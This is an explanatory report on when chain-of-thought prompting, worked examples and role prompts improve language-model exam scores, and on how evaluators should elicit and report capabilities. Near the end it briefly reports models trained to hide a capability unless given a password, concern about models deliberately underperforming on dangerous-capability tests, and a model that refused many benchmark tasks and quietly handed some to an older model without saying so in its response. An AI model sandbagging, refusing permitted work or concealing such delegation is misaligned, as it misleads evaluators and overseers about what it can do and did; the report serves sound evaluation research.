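Some unreadable answers are the model's fault rather than the program's. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the program failed on 1.3% of 500 responses checked by hand. It attributes 47% of such failures to several contradictory answers, 31% to an answer buried in thousands of tokens, and 22% to faults such as endless repetition. The paper treats these as failures of the model but leaves them out of its accuracy figures. Excluding contradictory answers and endless repetition seems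 wrong, since a model that can't settle on an answer has failed the question. But an answer buried in a long text may well be correct, and a human marker would give it credit.

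## Do models trained to reason still gain from the instruction or from a worked example?

Reasoning models gain little from an instruction to think step by step, because they already write a long chain of thought before they answer. On hard science questions, the instruction raised the average scores of two models by about three percentage points and lowered a third model's by about the same amount. Comparing the same model with its reasoning switched on and off is more useful. Reasoning still helps most in mathematics, but it now also tends to raise scores on general-knowledge questions, where prompted steps often lowered them.

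### The instruction on hard science questions

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested five ordinary models and three reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and another told it to think step by step. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

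Among the ordinary models, the instruction raised the average score most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7). The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, wasn't statistically significant. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The reasoning models took 20–80% longer with the instruction, or about 10 to 20 extra seconds per request.

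The reasoning models presumably reasoned under both prompts, so the instruction could only add to what they were already doing. Many ordinary models also wrote a short chain of thought in a third condition, which had no instruction and no required answer format. Meincke and colleagues report that asking such models for steps made little difference. Part of the gain over direct answering therefore arises because the direct-answer prompt forbids steps that the model would have written unprompted.

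All of these questions are about science, so the study can't show whether the instruction still lowers scores in history or law. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compared trained and prompted reasoning at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Trained reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy by about five points, while a CoT prompt lowered Llama 3.1's from 30.0% to 27.4%. But on a second test set, prompted reasoning raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3%, so it doesn't reliably lower accuracy on this task either.

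### Why a higher average can come with less consistency

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times. With the instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on this measure by 10.1 points (20 questions), GPT-4o showed no significant change, and the other three ordinary models got significantly worse. Those three included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest gain in average score, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell by 17.2 points (34 questions). Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 13.1 points.

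The two measures can disagree because they are sensitive to different questions. Suppose an exam has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. When a model answers directly, it always gets the easy ones right and each hard one right 20% of the time. When it writes out its steps, it gets the easy ones right 98% of the time and the hard ones 45% of the time.

| Measure, over 25 attempts per question | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
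| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 60.0% | 71.5% |
| Questions right at least 13 times | 50.0% | 65.3% |
| Questions right at least 23 times | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Questions right all 25 times | 50.0% | 30.2% |

The average rises because the model does much better on hard questions. But a long chain of thought also gives the model more chances to make an error, so the number of perfect records falls. Even a 2% error rate leaves only a 60% chance of 25 correct answers in a row (0.98²⁵ = 0.60).

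The average is the right comparison for most exam results in earlier sections. The stricter count matters more to someone who needs the same question answered correctly every time.

### What remains when reasoning is off

Turning reasoning off in a hybrid model often leaves a good deal of it in place, which limits how well these models can show what reasoning adds. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems. The model scored 63% with reasoning on and 24% with it off, but it still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. The 39-point gain is therefore the difference between long and shorter reasoning.

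*Thinking Inertia* measured how often this happens in different subjects. The tested models ran with reasoning off, and a second model judged whether the text each one wrote before its answer contained at least one step of inference. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. The table shows the results on MMLU.

| Model, reasoning off | Humanities, correct | Humanities, answers with steps | STEM, correct | STEM, answers with steps |
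| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 56.6% | 83.0% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.6% | 4.1% | 91.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.1% | 49.8% | 90.6% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5% | 82.7% | 94.4% | 83.5% |

Qwen3-32B wrote steps for 60% of the STEM questions but only 4% of the humanities questions. The baseline for switching its reasoning on would therefore already include steps in most STEM answers but almost no humanities answers. This would understate the STEM gain and make the difference between the subjects look smaller than it is. Qwen3-235B has the same problem to a lesser degree. The other two models wrote steps about equally often in both categories, so the distortion depends on the model.

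With reasoning turned off, adding "Think step by step" brought back much of the written reasoning in many models, so the instruction can still matter for a hybrid model in this mode. The main exception was GPT-5.4, which usually still gave only the answer on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

Telling the six models to give the final answer without any reasoning cut the share of multiple-choice answers with steps from 45.6% to 5.4%. For the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this lowered average accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro from 77.7% to 72.7%. In another test, the researchers started each reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, which the model had to fill before writing anything else, and accuracy fell to 59.9%. About 12% of those replies had no usable answer in the box, which could account for roughly half of the fall from 77.7%. The rest of the fall suggests that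 models in the ordinary "off" setting benefit from writing steps that an evaluator might assume are absent.

### Gains from switching reasoning on

The next table compares accuracy with reasoning off and on in three studies.

| Test | Model | Off | On | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, STEM subjects | Qwen3-4B, retrained | 86.7% | 91.0% | +4.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | Qwen3-4B, retrained | 75.6% | 78.4% | +2.8 |
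| Easy questions in 72 fields | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | +1.9 |
| Easy questions in 72 fields | Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | +1.4 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.1% | 58.3% | +26.2 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | Qwen3-235B | 18.9% | 55.5% | +36.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 63% | +39 |

The MMLU results come from *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), which tried to separate the two modes more cleanly. One version of the model gained 2.8 points overall and 4.3 in STEM. Since STEM makes up 22.5% of MMLU, that works out to a gain of about 2.4 points in the other subjects. A second version, with separate internal pathways for the two modes, gained 4.5 points in STEM and about 2.0 in the other subjects.

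The gap of roughly two points is smaller than the six-point gap in the Hong Kong study, and both groups of subjects now gain. The evidence is still thin, because the results come from one small model, and a version based on the older Qwen2.5-7B did better on the STEM questions without reasoning (92.2%) than with it (88.9%). The non-STEM average also combines history and law with many other subjects, so it can't show whether each subject gained.

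The easy and hard questions come from *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), and the selection criteria partly create the contrast between them. The easy set consists of newly written questions that Llama-4-Maverick, a non-reasoning model, answered correctly eight times out of eight, plus some simple mathematics. One easy question is how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. For the hard set, Aggarwal and colleagues chose tasks on which a small Qwen3 model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it by more than ten points. The results show how much reasoning can matter on such tasks, but they don't estimate its value on an ordinary exam.

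Short factual questions now fit the old pattern less well. In the recall experiments described earlier, reasoning raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy by more than the STEM gain in the table, though the recall questions had no answer options and left far more room to improve.

A model that can choose when to reason may still do so on recall subjects. *When2Think* (2026) trained a model to decide between reasoning and answering immediately, then tested it on MMLU-Pro. The model chose to reason on every question in history, law, philosophy, economics and health, though this doesn't show that reasoning helped. It skipped reasoning noticeably often only in mathematics, so what it had learned about when to skip reasoning didn't carry over to other subjects.

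### A controlled comparison by task and model size

Comparing a hybrid model's two modes can't show what training to reason adds, because the model has had that training in both. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) instead trained pairs of models that differed only in the kind of answers they learned from. The researchers had Qwen3-235B answer each training question twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other.

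The table shows how many points higher the reasoning-trained model scored after training on a general set of 1.3 million questions. Three language models marked the answers by majority vote, so format problems are less likely to explain the difference than in many of the studies above.

| Model size | Mathematics, multiple choice | General, multiple choice | Mathematics, open | General, open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
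| 0.5 billion | +1.3 | −6.1 | +4.7 | +16.4 |
| 1.5 billion | +14.8 | −0.2 | +19.6 | +23.5 |
| 3 billion | +10.6 | +3.6 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| 7 billion | +21.8 | +5.2 | +21.3 | +14.0 |
| 14 billion | +14.7 | +8.1 | +21.1 | +8.1 |

On this experiment's multiple-choice questions, reasoning still helped more in mathematics than in general subjects, by 7 to 17 points at every model size. It lowered scores in general subjects only in the two smallest models, and the drop at 1.5 billion parameters was negligible. From 3 billion parameters upwards, it raised scores in both mathematics and general subjects.

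The general multiple-choice questions test commonsense, elementary science and miscellaneous knowledge. The open ones mostly require finding an answer in a passage or following detailed formatting instructions. Neither group closely resembles a history exam, and the large gains on the open questions provide little evidence about recall.

Boizard and colleagues compare accuracy for a given amount of computation and conclude that the answer format predicts the value of reasoning better than the subject does. Answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long, so a developer could use the same computation for a larger ordinary model. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training computation. On open questions, reasoning models with 7 billion parameters or more were worth the extra computation.

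They found the same contrast between formats in law, code and physics, using one multiple-choice test and one open test for each. This is weaker evidence about format because the two tests in each subject also differ in content. The law tests, for instance, come from separate collections. In the table, subject still matters a good deal for raw accuracy on multiple-choice exams.

The training material mattered too. When the models learned only from mathematics, reasoning lowered the smallest model's general multiple-choice score by 14.9 points but raised the largest one's by 8.7. This suggests that larger models can apply reasoning learned from mathematics to general questions, while very small ones can't.

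### Worked examples for stronger models

In the Hong Kong study, adding a solved example to the instruction raised STEM scores for only 11 of 20 models. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, 2025) examined why examples help some models and not others. They tested models on GSM8K and the harder MATH, telling them to reason step by step in every condition and varying only the examples.

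On GSM8K, prompts with no examples scored highest once Cheng and colleagues changed the marking program to read answers from a marked box. The standard program took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples often put their answer in the box and then kept writing. Eight examples had seemed to help under the standard program, but they had mainly taught the models to finish in a way it could read.

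A test with damaged examples supports this. Under the original marking, the examples kept some of their benefit when "xxx" replaced both the questions and the reasoning but the closing phrase "So the answer is" remained. When that phrase was removed too, scores returned to the level without examples.

With corrected marking, Cheng and colleagues tried several ways to choose examples, such as picking the most complex or the most similar to the question. For strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, almost none of these methods beat the plain instruction, and the few gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points. Older or weaker models did improve, notably Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. This fits the 2022 results, when eight examples beat the instruction alone by eight points on GSM8K. The 2022 models needed examples of how to work through a problem, which newer models have mostly learned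 to do in training.

To check whether the usual examples were too simple for strong models, the team tried solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and by Qwen2.5-Max. These worked better than the traditional examples but usually did not beat the plain instruction. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B on MATH when it was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference, which suggests that the models were making little use of the content.

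This study tested only ordinary models, not ones trained to reason. The best-known evidence on reasoning models comes from DeepSeek-R1's developers, who found that examples in the prompt lowered its performance. A short worked solution may lead a reasoning model to write less than it otherwise would, but the drop alone doesn't establish that. The research on strong ordinary models also covers only mathematics, where they can already set out a solution. An example might still help with an unfamiliar kind of task, as it did with the task-assignment stories described earlier.

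### Assigning the model a role

Some prompts combine the instruction with a role, such as "You are an expert mathematician". Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 ordinary models and seven benchmarks in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Their baseline prompt did not mention steps, so models could still write them. The table averages the published results for all 20 models on grade-school mathematics and trivia.

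| Test | Question only | With step-by-step instruction | With instruction and assigned role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 77.4% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA | 67.1% | 68.8% | 69.6% |

The instruction added only 1.1 points in mathematics, whereas it added 30 points for GPT-3 on the same benchmark in 2022. It helped slightly more with trivia, where 18 of the 20 models improved, compared with 13 in mathematics. The models almost certainly wrote out their solutions to mathematics problems without being asked, since four models of similar ability averaged just 26.1% on GSM8K when Sprague and colleagues made them answer directly.

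The instruction could add more on trivia than on mathematics because fewer models were likely to write steps for trivia by default. The results therefore don't show that reasoning now helps more with trivia. TriviaQA also comes with supporting documents, and if the prompts included them, the questions tested reading as well as recall.

The role added about another point on each test, which is probably an overestimate. For each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues tried several combinations of role and position in the prompt and reported the one that scored best on the same questions. The best of several noisy results will usually look better than a single baseline, even if roles have no effect.

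Their largest gain was 44 points, for Gemma-3-12B on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options. It scored 23.2% with the instruction and 67.3% with a role. But the same model scored 85.2% on GSM8K with the instruction alone, so it is hard to believe that it was close to guessing on algebra. The marking program took the earliest valid answer, and the role probably changed the layout of the output so that the program found the right one more often.

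The results with unsuitable roles also suggest a formatting problem. Gemma-2-9B scored 3.9% on the algebra problems as a poet, far below the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini scored 20.1% as a poet but 79.5% as a politician, slightly better than with its best expert role. Khan and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason, so it is still unknown whether a role helps those models.

### Less room for a gain

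Current models already score so high on many standard exams that no prompt could raise their scores much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 94.4% of the MMLU STEM questions correctly with reasoning off, so it could gain at most 5.6 points. Qwen3-235B, the 2025 model used as the teacher in the controlled study, averaged 94.6% on multiple-choice mathematics and 95.4% on general multiple-choice questions.

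This ceiling can also reverse the apparent split between subjects, because a subject with more errors can gain more points even if reasoning corrects a smaller share of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.5% in the humanities, leaving 16.5 points to gain. If reasoning corrected half of its STEM errors and a quarter of its humanities errors, its score would rise by 2.8 points in STEM and 4.1 points in the humanities.

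## How should evaluators choose prompts when they want to know what a model can do?

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should try several prompts, pick the one that scores best on practice questions, and report its score on questions not used to choose it. Recall questions and calculations may need different prompts. Evaluators who only want to rank models have good reasons to use one fixed prompt instead, although the ranking can depend heavily on the prompt chosen.

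*Elicitation* is the choice of prompts, tools and settings that bring out the best performance a model is capable of. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques besides better prompts, including giving the model a Python interpreter or internet access, generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training computation 5- to 20-fold would.

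### Why a score is a lower bound

A score of 75% under one prompt shows that a model can score about 75%, but the model might score higher under a prompt that nobody tried. So a test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it.

With five plain examples in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 47.4% on the Hong Kong questions, below the 50.2% scored by Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model. Claude scored 72.3% on the same questions with zero-shot CoT, so its lower score is correct as a minimum but underestimates what it could do by at least 24.9 points.

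According to *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from a 2025 machine-learning conference, people have found ways to elicit previously hidden capabilities from models long after their release. To compare elicitation techniques, the researchers trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. With an ordinary prompt, these models would score low even though the capability was in their weights.

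A score of 60% on 200 questions has a 95% margin of error of almost 7 points, so a safe minimum for the model's test performance is about 53%. The model may know fewer of the answers than that, because guessing raises scores. On a four-option exam, a model that knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 60%. If the questions leaked into the training data, the score may also be a poor guide to performance on similar questions that did not leak.

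### One prompt for all models, or the best prompt for each?

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a widely used public leaderboard, typically runs every model with a single prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports that HELM's creators wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". This aim is reasonable because most users don't spend a week tuning their wording, so a model that needs special wording is less useful to them. A fixed prompt also keeps the evaluator's effort from affecting the result. If each model gets its own tuned prompt, a developer can spend far longer tuning the prompt for its own model than for a competitor's.

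Giving every model the same prompt doesn't necessarily treat them equally. The Hong Kong direct-answering prompt, for instance, seems to have suited Claude badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, warns outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that an unsuitable prompt "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately". This objection is decisive for a risk assessment, because someone who wants to misuse a model can try as many prompts as they like.

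Evaluators can get some of both benefits by standardizing the search for a prompt instead of the prompt's wording. Every model gets the same candidate prompts, practice questions and search budget, and is then tested with the prompt that worked best for it. The International Network advises that marking should be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure capability. The search still isn't perfectly fair, since whoever wrote the candidate prompts may have had one model in mind.

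### How the prompt changes the Hong Kong ranking

The table gives overall scores for the three leading models in the study by Cao and colleagues.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answering | 74.9% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 74.1% | 72.4% | 72.3% |
| One-shot CoT | 75.8% | 72.2% | 66.8% |
| Best of these three in each category | 76.8% | 72.9% | 72.3% |

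With direct answering, DeepSeek-V3 leads Claude by 8.2 points, and Claude comes fifth, behind Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-Taiwan-70B. With zero-shot CoT, the lead shrinks to 1.8 points and Claude is level with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 ranks first with every prompt, but Claude looks nearly as good with zero-shot CoT and clearly worse with direct answering.

In STEM, the top-scoring model depends on the prompt. GPT-4o scores highest with direct answering (75.0%) and one-shot CoT (82.1%), but Claude scores highest with zero-shot CoT (81.7%). If each model uses its best prompt, the three score within 1.1 points of one another.

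The last row of the table lets a model use a different prompt for each category. DeepSeek-V3 did best with one-shot CoT in STEM (81.0%) and the social sciences (75.6%), and with direct answering in the humanities (76.0%) and "other" (74.8%). Weighting these scores by the number of questions gives:

(6,158 × 81.0 + 4,834 × 75.6 + 8,904 × 76.0 + 6,802 × 74.8) / 26,698 = 76.8

That is one point higher than its score with the best single prompt in the table. Claude gains nothing from choosing a prompt for each category, because zero-shot CoT was its best prompt in all four.

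Trying more prompts raises the estimate again. If the candidates also include the prompts with one to five plain examples, DeepSeek-V3 reaches about 77.7%. Its best single prompt, now the one with three plain examples, scores 75.9%. An evaluator who kept adding prompts would keep finding slightly higher scores, but at some point the increases would be mostly luck.

### Choosing on the test questions

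When an evaluator picks the prompt with the highest score on a set of questions, that prompt is likely to be both good and lucky. Suppose an evaluator runs ten equally good prompts on the same 200 questions. If any two prompts disagree about as often as in the first worked example (one right and the other wrong on 13% of questions), luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.8 points around their shared average. The highest of ten such scores is typically 1.54 standard deviations above that average, so the winner will look about 2.8 points better than it is. With 1,000 questions, the overstatement is about 1.2 points.

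The Hong Kong benchmark is so large that luck in choosing prompts hardly affects the 76.8%. Even if DeepSeek-V3's three prompts were equally good, choosing the highest-scoring one in each of four categories would add only about 0.3 points by luck. The model's STEM scores of 74.5%, 78.1% and 81.0% also differ by far more than luck could explain, so most of the one-point gain is probably real.

Choosing prompts more finely than by category is riskier. Picking the best of three equally good prompts separately in each of the 66 subjects would add about a point to the score by luck, as much as the gain from choosing by category. Picking a prompt separately for each question would make the score meaningless, since the evaluator would be using the answer key to decide which answer to count.

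A prompt's wording can greatly affect accuracy on single questions but have little effect on the overall score. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. On one question, its accuracy was 61 percentage points higher when the prompt began "Please answer the following question" rather than "I order you to answer the following question". On another, the "I order you" version did better by 63 points. Over the whole test, GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the two versions. GPT-4o mini did better with the polite version on one of three measures, by 6.6 points.

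The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, because luck on the first set won't carry over to the second. The International Network recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things by hand, 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. It describes tuning on the questions used for the reported score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

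Those proportions are a rule of thumb, and they suit large tests better than small ones. A quarter of the Hong Kong benchmark is about 6,700 questions, enough for a standard error of half a point. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, which at 70% accuracy would give a standard error of 6.5 points, larger than most differences between prompts. On a small test, an evaluator can split the questions in half, choose a prompt on each half, score it on the other half and average the two results. Every question then counts towards the score without influencing the prompt used to answer it.

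### Structured prompts on HELM

Aali and colleagues measured how much a public leaderboard's results depend on its prompt. They ran six models on seven HELM benchmarks with HELM's usual prompt and four alternatives. The usual prompt has no examples and doesn't ask for steps. The first alternative put the same instruction in a different template, and the second added step-by-step reasoning. For the other two, software searched for good solved examples, and in one case for good instructions too.

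Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new template, 66.2% when the prompt asked for reasoning steps, and 66.3% with the more elaborate prompt searches. Nearly all the improvement came from asking for steps. When each model used its best prompt, the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

Some of those changes are too small to mean much. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the usual prompt and trailed by 2.2 with the best ones. The change is much more convincing on MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculating a value from a patient's notes. o3-mini led by 34.0% to 21.0% with the usual prompt, and Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% with the best ones. OpenAI had trained o3-mini to reason without being asked, so the usual prompt held back only Claude.

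The software tuned the prompts without using the test questions, but Aali and colleagues then picked the best of the five methods for each model by its test score. This had little effect on the average gain over HELM's prompt, which was 6.1 points with the best method for each model and would have been 5.7 with zero-shot CoT for every model.

Tuning a prompt can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro test questions kept separate from the tuning, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with the plain step-by-step prompt and 56.5% with a prompt from the most elaborate search. The search had only 35 questions for building examples and 35 for comparing prompts, so it may have settled on a prompt that suited those few.

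Compared with the same template without reasoning, zero-shot CoT added an average of 9.6 points on MedCalc-Bench but less than 3 on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions that test mostly knowledge. The top models already scored about 90% on HeadQA, which left less room for a gain. Even so, an evaluator who reported one average for "medicine" would hide the difference between the two benchmarks.

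A prompt's template can affect a model's score as much as reasoning does. On GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.4% with HELM's prompt and 55.8% with the new template, and adding reasoning left the score at 55.8%. An evaluator who compared only the first and last prompts would have attributed the 15.4-point gain to CoT, when it came from the template.

Tests also differ in their default prompts. The published subject scores for MMLU-Pro come from chain-of-thought prompts. GPQA's reference prompt, which Meincke and colleagues used as their baseline, specifies a reply in the form "The correct answer is" and doesn't mention steps. When they removed the format instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 points, but the share it answered correctly more than half the time hardly changed. An evaluator who uses both defaults will therefore measure different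 things on the two tests.

### Tools, repeated answers and equal computation

A CoT prompt is only one way to improve a model's performance, and for calculation a tool may work better. In the planning experiment described earlier, a Python interpreter beat written steps by 22 points on word problems with large numbers. For recall, the equivalent tool is a search engine, but a test with search measures what a person could achieve with the model and the internet, and reveals little about the facts in the model's weights. A risk assessment may need results both with and without search.

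Repeated sampling, or asking the same question several times, measures different things depending on how the evaluator combines the answers. Pass@5, which accepts any right answer out of five, makes sense when the user can check answers easily, for example by running a program. On a four-option exam, however, blind guessing would score 76% under pass@5 (1 − 0.75⁵), so a high score would mean very little.

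A majority vote is more useful when nobody can check the answers, but it only makes the model's most common answer more likely. If each of five independent attempts has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If that chance is 40% and all the wrong attempts agree, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Sprague and colleagues call for comparing methods with equal computation, which makes sense when an evaluator wants to know whether written steps are a good use of it. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has no reason to limit computation and should use about as much as a determined user would. In both cases, the evaluator should count output tokens as well as prompt tokens. Aali and colleagues call zero-shot CoT the most cost-effective method because it adds only 164 tokens to the prompt, against roughly 1,800 for the tuned examples. That figure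 leaves out the written steps, though the researchers limited every output to under 200 tokens.

Reasoning models gain little from being told to think, so the reasoning-effort setting probably matters more than the prompt's wording. The International Network notes that higher effort generally improves performance but that the benefit varies by field, and it asks evaluators to report the setting.

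### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Developers and government institutes also use biology and chemistry questions to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A low score may reassure people, so it matters a lot whether a poor prompt caused it.

If a model scores the same on such a set with direct answering and with chain of thought, the evaluator still can't conclude that the test has elicited all the model's knowledge. Both methods can miss a fact that the model has encoded, and chain of thought may also have corrected some answers while making others wrong.

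Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 four-option questions correctly both with and without CoT. If CoT changes 25 answers from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, the model answers 145 questions correctly under at least one prompt. It doesn't necessarily know the extra 25 answers, because guessing could produce most of them. A model that knew 93 answers and guessed the other 107 at random each time would average about 120 correct under both prompts, and about 20 answers would switch in each direction by chance.

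To separate knowledge from guesses, the evaluator could re-ask the 25 newly correct questions several times with the options shuffled. A model that can recall the answer should keep choosing it, whereas guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. Removing the options would be a stricter test, because a model can rarely guess the answer without them.

Recall and reasoning questions may also need different settings. For example, a test might be 70% recall and 30% calculation, with a score of 65% triggering further investigation.

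| Prompt | Recall | Calculation | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answering | 70% | 40% | 61.0% |
| Chain of thought | 66% | 60% | 64.2% |
| The better prompt for each type | 70% | 60% | 67.0% |

Neither prompt reaches the trigger on its own, but the combination does, and a real user could easily switch between them. The evaluator should use practice questions to choose a prompt for each question type. For recall questions, the candidates should include the model's trained reasoning and a prompt that asks the model to list related facts first. This is compatible with the International Network's advice to measure the components of a capability separately.

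Refusals can also lower a score, so developers test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they haven't trained to refuse harmful requests. In the system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so testing it alone would have measured its willingness rather than its capability.

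Outside evaluators often have only a model's public version. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused about 35% of the tasks on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. It also flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through the task. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the response. The evaluators sensibly compared Fable 5 with other models both on tasks where it had produced every answer itself and on tasks where Opus 4.8 had contributed some or all of the response.

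Outsiders may not be able to judge how well a model was elicited, even when the developer publishes its results. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model is unlikely to have crossed the company's "CB-2" threshold for chemical and biological risk. But the reviewers suspect that elicitation was poor in one of the automated tests, and say they would need more information to be certain.

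### What current guidance asks for

Early guidance treated chain of thought as a minimum. In March 2024, METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, recommended giving models the best available tools and, at the very least, the ability to reason in writing (METR, 2024). This is plainly right for the models METR was writing about, which carry out long tasks with a command line. On recall questions, however, telling a model to write out its steps could lower its score.

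The AI Security Institute now asks its researchers to try every prompting technique that could help, including chain of thought. They must also set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test data from leaking into the tuning, and report failed experiments as well as successful ones. Recording failures stops colleagues from repeating them and shows how many prompts researchers tried before finding one that worked.

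The code of practice under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and to minimising the risk that a test misses a capability or that a model deliberately underperforms. Their elicitation must at least match the skills of people who might misuse the model and the tools it will have in normal use. They must also provide enough computing power for repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is.

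The code is voluntary, but the Act's rules for such models are mandatory. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The standard is demanding, but companies decide what counts as state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the standard with what eight developers had reported. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both concern the amount of computation, so a reader still wouldn't know which prompts the company tried.

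*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers automated tests like the ones in this report. NIST describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments on them until the end of March 2026.

### What to report

A Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says that evaluators should give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. For an exam score that depends on a prompt, this takes about a page:

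- **Results by category and prompt.** Give the accuracy for every prompt tried, with the number of questions and a margin of error. Separate recall from reasoning questions where possible, because a label such as "STEM" covers both.
- **Missing answers.** For each prompt and category, give the share of answers that the marking program couldn't read, that a length limit cut off, that the model refused to give, or that another model supplied. Without these shares, nobody can say how much of Llama-3.1-70B's collapse on the Hong Kong benchmark was real.
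- **Computation.** State the reasoning setting, the average number of tokens written per question, the tools available, and the number of attempts and how they were combined.
- **Choice of prompt.** List the prompts that lost as well as the one that won, say which questions decided between them, and state whether every model got the same search. If the evaluator chose the prompt on the reported questions, the report should say so next to the score.
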